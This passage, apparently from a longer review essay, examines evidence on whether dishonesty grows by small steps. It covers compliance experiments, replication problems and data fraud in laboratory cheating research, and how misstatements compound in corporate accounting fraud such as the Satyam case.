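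Anderson and colleagues do not claim that the theory is accurate. Their findings are a reason to be careful with stories of fraud that began with one small lie. If people already expect wrongdoing to develop this way, they may remember the early offenses that fit the pattern and forget long periods in which nothing got worse. Fraudsters and their former colleagues may do the same when they explain a scandal.

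Observers may also expect small wrongs to grow and still miss a slow decline, because the expectation puts them on guard only if they recognize the small wrong. Anderson and colleagues asked people about someone who had plainly done something wrong. In the penny-jar experiment, however, the first estimate outside the permitted 10 percent was $11.21 for a jar holding $10.01, which an approver could reasonably take for an honest mistake.

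## Small requests that lead to large ones

A bookkeeper whose manager asks for help with false accounts has to take part in the misconduct, not just let it pass. The closest research is on the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request comes before a large one. The experiments usually compare people who receive both requests with people who receive only the large one, so they measure Δ, the gradual rate of agreement minus the abrupt rate. Nearly all of the requests are harmless.

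### The household survey and the lawn sign

The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported the first two experiments in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). In one, a caller asked housewives in Palo Alto, California, to let a team of five or six men into their homes for two hours to list every household product they used. Three days earlier, the caller had contacted three of the four groups, each of 36 women:

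| Earlier contact | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| Answered eight questions about household products | 53% |
| Agreed to answer, but the caller never asked the questions | 33% |
| Heard about the survey, but received no request | 28% |
| None | 22% |

Women who had answered the caller's questions agreed to the large request more often than women who had received no earlier call, by 31 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 9 to 52). Familiarity with the caller seems to explain little of this difference. It is less clear whether the women had to answer the questions or only agree to answer them, because the difference between those two groups could be due to chance (interval −3 to 42 points).

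In the other experiment, a visitor asked residents either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition. The sign or petition was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different person from a different organization asked to put up a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. A photograph showed the sign hiding much of a house.

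Only 17 percent of people with no earlier visit agreed, compared with 76 percent of those whose first request was for the small driving sign. In each of the other three groups, 47 or 48 percent agreed, including the group first asked to sign a petition about the beauty of California. Each group had only 19 to 25 people, so the rates are imprecise, but all four groups that received a first request had rates far above 17 percent.

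Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a blog post for psychology teachers, notes that these percentages include everyone the first visitor approached, and that the original article doesn't say how many of them agreed to the small request. Including everyone is the right way to estimate Δ, but without the number who agreed, we can't be sure that agreeing, rather than just being asked, caused the effect. Both experiments also recorded only whether people agreed, and nobody went on to inspect a cupboard or put up a large sign.

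### Why a first yes might matter

Freedman and Fraser suggested that agreeing to a small request changes how people see themselves. A woman who has answered a stranger's questions may decide that she is the kind of person who helps with such things, and then behave accordingly. Later researchers connected this idea to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behavior.

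People may also want to be consistent, and feel awkward refusing something that seems to follow from what they have already done. Or they may feel involved with the requester, since refusing someone is harder after a friendly exchange.

If involvement with the requester is the cause, the effect should disappear when someone else makes the second request. It didn't in the lawn-sign experiment. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, tested this more directly by varying who made the second request and whether it came immediately or two days later. The small request increased agreement except when the same person asked again immediately. In that case, people agreed less often than those who had received only the large request, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if involvement were the cause. Perhaps people felt that they had just done this person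 a favor and didn't owe another.

Self-perception theory also predicts that people who refuse a request will come to see themselves as less helpful, and so agree less often to later ones. In *To comply or not comply*, Snyder and Cunningham (1975) telephoned 30 people and asked them to answer eight questions, which almost anyone would accept, and asked 32 others to answer 50, which almost anyone would refuse. A different organization then asked both groups to answer 30 questions. Compared with people who had received no earlier call, the first group agreed more often and the second less often, as the theory predicts.

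If people agree to a second request because the first led them to see themselves as helpful, then paying them for the first should weaken the effect. Someone paid to answer a survey can attribute their answering to the money instead of their own helpfulness. *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) pooled earlier experiments and found that the technique's success depended on whether the first request came with an incentive.

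There is also some evidence for the consistency explanation. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, found that the technique worked better on people with a strong preference for consistency and could backfire on people with a weak one. But the two explanations overlap, because a person who values consistency may also be more inclined to act on a new view of themselves.

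In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) asked some students to sign a letter to the president supporting aid for the homeless, then telephoned them a few days later to ask for help with a food drive. Signing the letter made students more likely to help only if they had a clear and stable idea of who they were. This fits poorly with the simplest version of self-perception, which might lead one to expect the reverse, since people who are unsure of themselves have more to learn from their own behavior.

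Dolinski (2009) raises a more basic problem. People grant and refuse several requests on an ordinary day. If each answer changed their view of themselves, it's hard to see how one extra yes to a researcher, among so many others, could still matter two weeks later.

Jerry Burger's 1999 review, *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure*, concludes that several processes operate at once and can work against each other. The effect tends to be stronger when people carry out the first request rather than only agree to it, when they are told they are helpful, or when the second request continues the first. It tends to weaken or reverse when the same person makes the second request without a pause, or when people learn that few others agree. This account fits the mixed results well, but it has so many parts that it would be hard to refute with any single experiment.

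### A smaller effect than the original

Later experiments have mostly found much smaller effects than Freedman and Fraser did. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed the first 15 years of research and found a weak overall effect. Nearly half the studies showed no effect or the opposite of the predicted one. In three experiments on recruiting blood donors, for example, making a small request first increased neither promises to give blood nor actual donations.

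Dillard and colleagues put the average correlation between receiving the small request first and agreeing to the large one at 0.17, even under the best conditions. For two groups of equal size, the correlation is related to Δ by

*r* = Δ ÷ (2√(*p*(1 − *p*)))

where *p* is the share of all participants who agree. When half of them agree, *r* equals Δ, so a correlation of 0.17 means that about 58 percent agree with the small request first and 42 percent without it. On the same scale, the household survey produced a correlation of about 0.32, and the comparison between the small driving sign and no earlier visit about 0.59.

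To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.17, an experiment needs about 130 people per group. With 36 per group, as in the household survey, the chance is only about 30 percent. Many of the experiments that Beaman and colleagues counted as failures may therefore have missed a real but small effect. Small experiments can also make an effect look too large if researchers publish the results that came out large by chance and leave the others unpublished.

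Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated Freedman and Fraser's procedure in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. The technique worked in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. People had also become less willing to agree at all, which makes an effect harder to detect because two rates near zero can't differ by much. The results give little reason to expect a small favor to triple agreement, but they don't rule out an effect of the size found in the meta-analyses. A large preregistered replication, with the sample size and analysis fixed in advance, would help settle the matter, but there doesn't seem to be one.

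### When a refusal comes first

A requester can also start with something far too large, wait for the refusal and then ask for what they wanted. Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced this "door-in-the-face" technique in 1975. In one experiment, they asked 72 students at Arizona State University to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Only 17 percent agreed when that was the only request. Among students who had first refused to volunteer at a juvenile detention center every week for two years, 50 percent agreed. A third group heard about both favors and could choose either, and 25 percent agreed to the zoo trip. The contrast between a large favor and a small one therefore can't explain most of the increase.

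Cialdini and colleagues attributed it to reciprocity. The requester seems to have made a concession by asking for less, and the other person feels they should make one too.

This technique has a better record in direct replication than the foot-in-the-door. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) made the same requests in Germany as the 1975 study and obtained similar rates of agreement. Their assistants approached 410 people at the University of Cologne, according to *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article Genschow wrote for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. People who had refused the extreme request were more likely to agree than people who had first heard another request about as small as the zoo trip, so asking twice was not enough to produce the effect. FORRT lists this as the only replication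 of the 1975 study on record.

Who makes the second request may explain why two seemingly contradictory techniques can both work. If saying yes makes people see themselves as helpful, saying no should make them see themselves as unhelpful, and the second request should fail. It did fail in Snyder and Cunningham's experiment, where a different organization made the second request and so had conceded nothing. In the zoo experiment, the same person immediately made a smaller request, and the pressure to return the concession apparently outweighed any change in self-image. Another experiment by Cialdini and colleagues supports this explanation, because starting with a large request failed when a different person made the second one.

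| | Small request first | Large request first |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Yes | No |
| Main explanation | People see themselves as helpful, or want to be consistent | People feel they should return a concession |
| Delay between requests | Makes little difference on average | Must be short |
| Second request from someone else | Can still work | Should fail |
| Average correlation in Dillard and colleagues' review | 0.17 | 0.15 |

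Reciprocity may not be the whole explanation. If people were returning a concession, a larger concession should produce more agreement, but a 1986 meta-analysis found it didn't. Tusing and Dillard (2000) found that people tend to see the situation as helping rather than bargaining. Guilt about having refused a good cause might explain the effect just as well.

The effect also seems weaker on what people do than on what they agree to do. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) pooled 35 years of research and found an average correlation of 0.126 with agreeing to the request, but only 0.052 with carrying it out. The second correlation was not statistically significant. Some people may agree just to end an uncomfortable conversation.

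A dishonest manager could try either technique. The manager might ask an accountant for a single backdated invoice and later ask for ten. Or the manager might ask for $5 million of invented revenue and, when the accountant refuses, ask for $1 million instead. If the second approach works for fraud, refusing the first improper request offers less protection than it seems to. But someone who refuses to commit fraud has let nobody down, so if the technique works through guilt, it may fail with fraud.

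### Requests to do something wrong

Dillard and colleagues found that both techniques need a prosocial request, meaning one that benefits other people or a good cause. This seriously limits how well the findings apply to wrongdoing. In the usual experiment, seeing oneself as helpful and seeing oneself as good both favor saying yes. With a dishonest request they conflict, because the person cannot both help the requester and be honest. A small favor beforehand could then make the person more or less likely to agree, depending on which self-image it brings to mind.

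In two field experiments in France, researchers asked strangers for help with something wrong. In Bordeaux in 2005, a man asked 74 pedestrians to hold his stepladder while he unscrewed a road sign to take home. About half of them had first been asked to answer a few questions for an opinion poll. Men seemed more likely to agree to help with the theft after the poll request (12 of 17, compared with 6 of 16 without it), while women seemed much less likely to agree (3 of 21, compared with 11 of 20).

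The increase among men falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), while the decrease among women is clearer (p = 0.006). For men and women combined, Δ is −0.08, with a confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.15. The same man made both requests without a pause, a combination that backfired in Chartrand and colleagues' experiment. Because answering a poll isn't wrong, the study tested whether a favor leads to a crime rather than whether a small wrong leads to a larger one.

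The other experiment came closer to that. A boy of 12 asked 160 adults in a bookshop to buy him a pornographic magazine. He first asked half of them to take it down from a high shelf, and all of them did. Of these, 21 percent then agreed to buy it, compared with 6 percent of the others. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 25 points.

The published article's figures don't support its conclusion that the technique worked only on men. The number who agreed rose from 4 of 40 to 13 of 40 among men and from 1 of 40 to 4 of 40 among women, so the odds of agreeing became 4.33 times as high in both sexes. The increase among women was not significant by itself because so few of them agreed under either condition. The article's test for a difference between the sexes probably measured something broader, because it has four degrees of freedom and a test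 for that difference alone would have only one.

Convenience could also explain the overall effect. People who had taken the magazine down were already holding it, while the others would have had to fetch it from a shelf two meters up. Having the boy ask some people to buy a copy within easy reach could have separated convenience from commitment.

It is also uncertain whether the data are sound. Critics have for years questioned the work of one of the article's authors, the marketing professor Nicolas Guéguen. In February 2025, another journal retracted five of his older papers, citing implausible methods and data among other problems, according to Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025). His university had cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019.

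*Social Influence*, which published the road-sign and magazine experiments, reviewed all of his articles in the journal and decided to attach warnings to four others. But Retraction Watch's *Bust size and hitchhiking author to earn four more expressions of concern* (2024) quotes Nick Brown, one of the critics who first examined the work, as saying that most of the remaining ten have the same problems. The two experiments are therefore a poor basis for any conclusion about wrongdoing, and the article that describes them reports that nobody had published a test of the technique with such requests before.

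The number of steps is another limitation. Most foot-in-the-door experiments have two, whereas Milgram's participants received a long series of commands to give stronger shocks. A few studies have added a request of intermediate size, and Goldman, Creason and McCall (1981) and Dolinski (2000) both found that people were then more likely to agree to the final request than after one small request alone. This gives the slippery-slope claim some support, but the extra request also meant extra contact, and the requests were ordinary favors. To show that the gradual increase matters, an experimenter would need another group that received two equally small requests before the large one.

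Offices also differ from doorsteps in ways that could weaken the technique. The same manager usually makes every request and pays the employee a salary, which gives the employee an obvious reason for having agreed and should leave their self-image unchanged. But the technique could also be stronger in an office, because an employee who refuses the tenth invoice may have to explain why they accepted the first nine, whereas a resident loses nothing by refusing a lawn sign.

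## How reliable laboratory cheating studies are, and whether they predict conduct outside

The experiments on gradual dishonesty belong to a much larger body of research on laboratory cheating, which has had serious problems with publication bias, failed replications and fabricated data. In the largest review of that research, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The Truth About Lies*, combined 558 experiments from 130 articles, with 44,050 observations in total. They put the tasks on a common scale, on which honest reporting scores 0 percent and claiming the maximum every time scores 100 percent:

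standardized report = (average report − honest average) ÷ (maximum report − honest average)

Honest rolls of a six-sided die average 3.5, so an average report of 4.24 gives 0.74 ÷ 2.5, or about 30 percent. The averages below leave out experiments that reminded people of ethics or told them how others had behaved:

| Task | Experiments in the review | Standardized report | Estimated share of people who lied |
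|---|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver game | 165 | 51% | 51% |
| Coin flip | 163 | 31% | 30% |
| Private die roll | 129 | 30% | 52% |
| Matrix puzzles | 101 | 17% | 48% |

About as many people lied about matrix puzzles as about die rolls, but they took much less of what they could have taken.

These averages depend on which experiments researchers happened to run. *Meaningless Means #3* (2023), a post on the blog Data Colada, points out that 48 of the 163 coin-flip results come from a single article, which tested three versions of a task in 16 countries. The prize was a chocolate, which may not have tempted many people. Counting that article once would raise the estimated share of liars in coin-flip tasks from 30 to 35 percent.

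The estimates for die rolls are also shaky because they depend on how few people reported the lowest result. Gerlach and colleagues assumed that nobody lies to get the lowest payment, and used the shortage of such reports to estimate the share of liars. In one experiment that they grouped with the die rolls, 60 students flipped a coin four times and earned a euro for every tail they reported. Nobody reported zero tails, so the method counted all 60 as liars. But only about four of the 60 would get zero tails by chance. Even if half of all students always told the truth, there would be about a 15 percent chance that nobody reported zero tails. After correcting some errors, Gerlach and colleagues still found that the share of liars was 20 percentage points higher in die-roll tasks than in coin-flip tasks.

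The review gives no direct estimate of Δ, because Gerlach and colleagues included only experiments in which each participant had a single chance to cheat. It does cast doubt on the assumption that rising pay makes cheating more tempting. In 33 studies that randomly assigned people to larger or smaller rewards, larger rewards increased dishonesty only in sender-receiver games. If people are about as likely to cheat on a puzzle for $2.50 as for 25 cents, experiments that raise the pay don't create the growing temptation needed to test the slippery-slope claim. However, the 33 studies gave different people different rewards, and someone who watches the rate rise from round to round may find the increase more tempting.

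### How many results would replicate

Gerlach and colleagues found signs of publication bias in almost all their measures. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) used 286 test results from 99 of the 130 articles to estimate how much this bias has weakened the evidence. By this estimate, about 38 percent of the significant results would be significant again in the same direction if researchers repeated the studies exactly.

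Bartoš based the estimate on the pattern of published z-scores, without repeating any studies. A z-score is an effect divided by its standard error, and a score above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. If many teams study an effect whose true size is 2.8 standard errors, their scores scatter around 2.8 and about 80 percent exceed 1.96. If the true size is only one standard error, about 17 percent do, and about 60 percent of those significant scores fall between 1.96 and 2.5, compared with 23 percent for the larger effect.

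Bartoš found a cluster of scores just above 1.96, which suggests that many of the studies were weak and reached significance by chance. The method fits a mixture of curves, for weaker and stronger studies, to the significant scores, then calculates the average chance that a repeat would succeed. The 95 percent confidence interval for that average is 26 to 49 percent.

The same curves can be used to estimate how many tests failed and were never published. About two-thirds of the published results were significant, but the curves imply that only about 8 percent of all tests were, or 82 in every 1,000, with an interval from 5 to 19 percent. In the worst case, 966 of those 1,000 tests are for effects that don't exist, and 48 of them give significant results by chance, while all 34 tests of real effects give significant results. Then 48 of the 82 significant results, or 59 percent, would be false.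 The interval for this percentage runs from 22 to 100 percent, so it shows little more than that the risk could be serious.

Bartoš alone decided which results to include, and could have favored those that made the field look bad. But his conclusions held even when he checked them by replacing a quarter of the scores with simulated ones from strong studies. A more important limitation is that all the articles appeared before 2019, and newer research may be better. The 38 percent is also an average, so it can't be used to judge whether any particular result would replicate.

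For a single result, the distance from the threshold is more informative. The table gives the approximate chance that an exact repeat with the same number of people would be significant, if the true effect were as large as the published one:

| Published result | Chance that an exact repeat succeeds |
|---|---|
| Writing excuses affects liars differently depending on their moral identity | 55% |
| More people cheat when pay rises in steps | 60% |
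| A fading brain signal predicts a larger next lie | 60% |
| Fewer people give a large bribe when a small one comes first | 90% |
| Self-serving lies grow over 60 trials | 90% |
| Observers approve more exaggerated estimates after a slow rise | 97% |

The figure for rising pay assumes that the published percentages come from the 73-student experiment. The figure for bribery uses the first study and assumes that a fifth of players in the gradual condition gave the large bribe. The real chances are probably all lower than those in the table, because published effects tend to be overestimates. The result about observers later failed to replicate, even though its high z-score made it look the safest in the table.

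### Moral reminders and signing first

Two other well-known failures concern ways of preventing cheating. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely asked some students to write down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and others to list ten books they had read in high school. All the students then worked on matrix puzzles. Among those who could cheat, students who had recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved 2.77 puzzles on average, compared with 4.22 for those who had listed books. The experiment became important evidence that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking well of themselves, an idea that also underlies the self-image account of the slippery slope.

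Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, using a procedure approved by the original researchers. The main analysis covered 4,674 people in 19 of the laboratories. Those who had recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more puzzles than those who had listed books, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.31, so there may be no difference.

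This replication can't show whether a reminder would restrain people who would otherwise cheat, because there was so little cheating to reduce. Participants who had listed books claimed only 0.15 more puzzles when they could cheat than when the experimenters could check their work, down from 1.16 in the original study. On Gerlach and colleagues' scale, the new figure is about 1 percent, compared with an average of 17 percent for matrix puzzles.

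The small stakes may partly explain the low rate of cheating. Only two participants, drawn at random, received $10 per puzzle, so with the original 229 participants each false claim was worth about nine cents on average. But that was apparently enough to produce cheating in 2008. Such a low rate would be a problem for research on gradual dishonesty, because an experimenter can't observe cheating grow if the task tempts almost nobody.

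The other failed replication concerns honesty declarations. In *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports*, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) found that people reported more honestly when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the end. Kristal and colleagues failed to replicate this in 2020. The journal later retracted the 2012 paper, which Ariely co-wrote and which contained fabricated data.

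### The case against Francesca Gino

Gino also co-wrote the signing paper with four others. In 2021, Harvard received allegations of research misconduct against her, and the Data Colada researchers say they had alerted the university to evidence of fraud in four studies she co-wrote. Carapezza (2025) reports in *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* that an internal investigation found her research relied on falsified data. Gino denies the allegations.

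The investigators' 1,288-page report became public because Gino sued Harvard and the Data Colada researchers. For a 2020 study with 599 participants, a forensic firm compared the data behind the published result with a file from Gino's account on a survey platform. Simmons (2024) argues in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* that the differences between the files show how someone changed the data to produce the result. Simmons is one of the researchers Gino sued, but readers can check the argument against the report.

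Harvard placed Gino on leave for two years, required her to request retractions, and revoked her tenure in 2025. In November 2026, a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims without a trial. The judge found that Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis", but emphasized that the ruling did not determine whether Gino had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*).

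Later that month, Gino asked the judge to reconsider her claim for breach of contract. She says Harvard's finding on the 2020 study relied on a timeline of computer files that experts on both sides disputed, as Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*. The court has not entered a final judgment, and Harvard's defamation counterclaim, which alleges that Gino gave the university a falsified dataset to rebut the accusations, is still pending.

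Several slippery-slope studies share authors with the affected papers. Gino and Bazerman, who co-wrote the signing paper, ran the experiments on observers. Ariely co-wrote the brain-imaging study with Garrett and colleagues, and the research on continuous cheating with Reeck. Gino is not a co-author on Welsh and colleagues' four experiments, but she co-wrote the 2014 article that gives cheating rates for two of the pay schedules. No one on the team that ran the bribery experiments co-wrote the signing paper.

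Shared authorship makes open data and independent replications more valuable for these other studies, but it proves nothing about their data. Studies by other researchers need open data and replications too.

### Whether people who cheat in the laboratory also cheat elsewhere

A result can replicate and still hold only in the laboratory. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, tested whether laboratory cheating predicts real misconduct among 279 public transport passengers in Lyon, France. The passengers rolled a die in private and reported the result for money. They also played a game in which they could buy or skip a ticket for an imaginary bus. Afterward, the researchers offered a new ticket in exchange for a validated one, which showed who had traveled without paying, and asked whether the passengers ever dodged fares.

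Passengers without a validated ticket were more likely to lie to the full extent in the die task. Smaller lies were most common among passengers who had a valid ticket but admitted to occasionally dodging fares. The researchers found a similar link among students, whom they overpaid at the end of a session to see who would point out the mistake.

Some of the passengers had just paid a fine when the researchers recruited them. This group behaved more honestly than other fare-dodgers in the die task, but not in the bus game. The die task may therefore reflect a person's recent experience as well as their lasting character. But inspectors don't choose whom to fine at random, and fined passengers who agree to join a study may be unusual.

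Some passengers without a ticket said they never dodged fares. They cheated less in the bus game, where the researchers could check their choices afterward, than their behavior in the die task would suggest. Fear of exposure may therefore hide dishonesty in tasks that leave a record. Similarly, Gerlach and colleagues found that standardized reports were 8 percentage points lower in experiments that deceived participants, perhaps because some participants became suspicious.

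Dai and colleagues describe several other comparisons between laboratory behavior and real conduct. Hanna and Wang found that Indian nurses who reported better die rolls were more likely to be absent from work. They also found that students who cheated on the task were more likely to want government jobs, but that result concerns who enters an organization rather than how people behave once they are in it. Cohn and Maréchal found that cheating in a coin-toss task predicted misbehavior among middle and high school students. Among prisoners, dishonesty about coin tosses was related to offenses committed in prison.

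A 2009 study of open-air markets by John List examined whether sellers broke promises to one another to fix prices. Sellers' cheating in an experiment that resembled their market was related to their cheating in the market itself, but their cheating in an abstract laboratory task was not closely related to either. The comparison included only 17 dishonest sellers. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

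Even if the same people cheat in the laboratory and outside it, we should expect only modest correlations, because chance strongly affects the result of a single coin flip or die roll. Suppose 20 percent of people always claim to have won and everyone else tells the truth. Half of the honest people win a coin flip anyway, so most reported wins come from honest people. If dishonesty correlates with fare-dodging at 0.3, reports of a single coin flip will correlate with fare-dodging at only about 0.12. A researcher would need about 520 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the link. With a die that pays only for a six, the correlation rises to 0.21, and about 170 people are enough.

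The amount of cheating in a laboratory is a poor guide to the amount elsewhere. Gerlach and colleagues estimated that 49 percent of people lied in laboratory experiments and 26 percent when researchers used the same kinds of task in the field. Researchers favored different tasks in the two settings, which explains part of the gap, but a difference of 15 percentage points remained after adjusting for the task, the participants and other features of the experiments. Students may see lying about a die as part of a game the experimenter has set up.

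### Whether the effect of small steps carries over

All these comparisons are about which people cheat, whereas the slippery-slope claim is about whether small steps make people cheat more. Even if a die task could identify every fare-dodger in Lyon, small steps might increase cheating in the laboratory but not on the tram. To test whether the effect carries over, researchers would have to estimate Δ in both settings.

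According to Dai and colleagues, Armantier and Boly (2013) studied bribery in one field experiment and two laboratory experiments, and found that changing the conditions had effects of similar direction and size in both settings. This gives some reason to trust laboratory comparisons between conditions, even when the overall rate of cheating differs from the rate outside. But nobody appears to have tested whether the difference between gradual and abrupt temptation is also similar in the laboratory and the field.

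Most of the tasks also take less than an hour, so they can show only effects that appear within minutes. They can support the claim that the order of temptations sometimes changes how much people cheat in one sitting, or that lies can grow over a few dozen opportunities. They can't show whether the change lasts until the next week. Someone who is comfortable lying by the 60th trial may feel as uneasy as ever the next morning. Dishonesty that builds over months would be just as hard to detect this way, so finding no effect in the laboratory doesn't rule it out.

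An employer could test the slippery-slope hypothesis over a longer period through its expense rules. Suppose it wants to raise the amount staff can claim without a receipt from $10 to $75. It could randomly assign half its branches to raise the limit in small steps over a year, and the other half to raise it all at once at the end. If claims just under $75 were then more common in the first group, this would support the hypothesis for conduct at work. The employer would need to keep comparing the branches for some months, because staff in the first group would have had more time to learn what they could get away with.

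The low stakes are harder to overcome, because no ethics committee would let researchers tempt people into serious crime. In Welsh and colleagues' experiment, the final temptation was $2.50 for each falsely claimed answer, which most people would still call a minor wrong. The experiment compares two routes to petty cheating, and its result may not apply to fraud. An accountant might stop for fear of prison, a risk that students in a laboratory don't face.

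Participants in most of these tasks cheat alone, but fraud outside the laboratory may involve colleagues. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), a meta-analysis of experiments with 10,923 people, notes that researchers have mainly studied individuals even though dishonesty is often social.

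## From optimistic reporting to accounting fraud

Company accounts record dishonesty over years instead of minutes, and with far higher stakes than any experiment. Because they lack random assignment, they can't be used to estimate Δ. They are also harder to interpret than die rolls, because a false profit figure can grow every year even if the people behind it become no more dishonest.

### Why a small overstatement grows

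Suppose a company's true profit grows by 5 percent a year, but its managers have promised investors 10 percent. In the second year, they make up the difference by counting some of January's sales in December. Those sales are then missing from the third year, so the managers have to replace them as well as cover the new shortfall:

new overstatement = (reported profit − true profit) + last year's overstatement

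| Year | True profit | Reported profit | Gap | New overstatement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 105 | 110 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 110.25 | 121 | 10.75 | 15.75 |
| 4 | 115.76 | 133.1 | 17.34 | 33.1 |

Within two years, the overstatement grows from about 5 to 29 percent of true profit. This growth follows arithmetically from pursuing the same target by the same method, so it does not require the managers to become less scrupulous.

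The longer they wait to stop, the further reported profit falls when they do, although this arithmetic doesn't explain why they keep going. If they stop in year 3, they have to report 105.25, which is 4 percent less than the year before, even though the business grew. If they wait until year 4, reported profit falls by 17 percent, and in year 5 by 34 percent. A manager who stops may also expose the earlier misstatements, whereas a student who stops cheating on math problems gives up only the next payment.

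Some overstatements grow more slowly than this. If the managers reported true growth in profit from year 3 onward without correcting the past, they would still have to borrow each year, but much less. Some tricks also take longer to reverse. A company that books an everyday cost as a long-term investment spreads the cost over many years, so only part of it returns the next year. Invented sales never reverse on their own, but they leave unpaid bills on the books that someone has to hide or write off.

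### Forty-nine enforcement cases

*Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* (Schrand and Zechman, 2012) looks for this pattern in 49 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission publicly accused, between 1996 and 2003, of misstating their accounts.

Schrand and Zechman classified 13 of the cases as fraud and the other 36 as "misreporting". In the fraud cases, the SEC named personal gain, through insider trading or higher pay, as the main motive and made at least one executive give up the proceeds. In most of the misreporting cases, the executives wanted to meet a budget or a market forecast, and in six they wanted a higher share price before raising money.

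The finding that about a quarter of the cases met the legal standard of intent is therefore the researchers' own judgment of the SEC's allegations, not a count of court verdicts. Schrand and Zechman state that the alleged misstatements in both groups were intentional, so the finding doesn't mean the other 36 companies made innocent mistakes. They suggest that the first misstatement in the misreporting cases was either an honest but overly optimistic estimate or a small deliberate exaggeration by someone who expected future profits to cover it.

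They tested this by matching each misreporting company with one of similar size in the same industry that the SEC had not accused. To find true profits, they subtracted the misstatements from the published figures. The table gives the median changes, with the number of accused companies in parentheses:

| | Misreporting | Matched companies | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| True profit, from the year before to the first year of misstatement | −38% (24) | −31% | −143% (8) |
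| True profit, first to second year | −51% (18) | +36% | −4% (6) |
| Size of misstatement, first to second year | +18% (21) | | +71% (6) |
| Size of misstatement, second to third year | +26% (9) | | +23% (4) |

Misstatements grew at the typical misreporting company, as the slippery-slope claim predicts, but also at the typical fraud company. Their growth therefore can't be used to tell whether a case began with optimism or with a plan to deceive.

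The growth also looks slow compared with the worked example, partly because Schrand and Zechman measured the difference between reported and corrected profit, which corresponds to the example's gap rather than to the new overstatement needed. If a gap of 5 grew by 18 percent and then 26 percent, it would reach only 7.4, but with full reversal the managers would need new overstatements of 5, 10.9 and 18.3.

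True profits fell by a similar amount in both groups in the first year. Schrand and Zechman conclude from this that the misreporting companies did not simply have worse luck than their matches, so their managers must have been more optimistic. The second year makes this less convincing. Profits halved at the typical misreporting company and rose by a third at the typical match. With 18 companies in each group, this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.20), but a sample this small can't establish that the two groups had equal luck.

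Losses were also more common among the misreporting companies in the second year. Without the misstatements, 53 percent of them would have reported a loss, compared with 16 percent of the matched companies. Schrand and Zechman give a p-value of 0.47 for this difference, but an ordinary comparison of 10 out of 19 with 3 out of 19 gives about 0.02. Some managers may have been no more optimistic than their peers in the first year and then faced a worse second year.

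### Measuring overconfidence

Schrand and Zechman trace the optimism to overconfident executives. Executives who expect trouble don't usually hire quickly, but the typical misreporting company increased its staff by 28 percent in the year before the misstatements began, compared with 11 percent at the matched companies.

Other measures gave mixed results. The accused executives did not differ clearly from their counterparts in age or sex. They had spent less time at their companies, although Schrand and Zechman had expected overconfident executives to have stayed longer. The accused executives also earned smaller salaries and bonuses. Schrand and Zechman count the smaller bonuses as evidence of overconfidence, because some economic models predict that mildly overconfident managers need less incentive pay. But they interpret the higher bonuses of executives in the fraud cases as a sign of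 extreme overconfidence. Pay is therefore a weak test of their theory, since both low and high pay can fit it.

Larger samples gave clearer results. Among 92 computer hardware and software companies, the SEC was more likely to accuse those whose chief executive earned far more than the next-highest-paid executive. One version of the overconfidence score also included the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report. But the SEC had accused only eight of the 92 companies.

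Schrand and Zechman also compared 167 accused companies from all industries with more than 53,000 yearly records of other companies. They classified executives as overconfident if their company met at least two of four criteria, such as unusually high investment or large acquisitions. By this measure, 61 percent of the accused companies had overconfident executives, compared with 47 percent of the others.

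The difference remained after Schrand and Zechman adjusted for sales growth and several other company characteristics. But a company that expands aggressively may have weak oversight as well as a confident boss, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the two. The larger samples also combine fraud and misreporting cases, so they can't show that overconfidence leads to the gradual kind in particular.

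### Satyam and HealthSouth

In January 2009, Ramalinga Raju, chairman of the Indian outsourcing company Satyam Computer Services, confessed to accounting fraud in a letter to the board. He wrote that it had started as "a marginal gap" between actual and reported operating profit. By the last quarter before the confession, Satyam was reporting an operating profit of 24 percent of revenue when the true figure was 3 percent. About $1 billion of the cash on its books did not exist.

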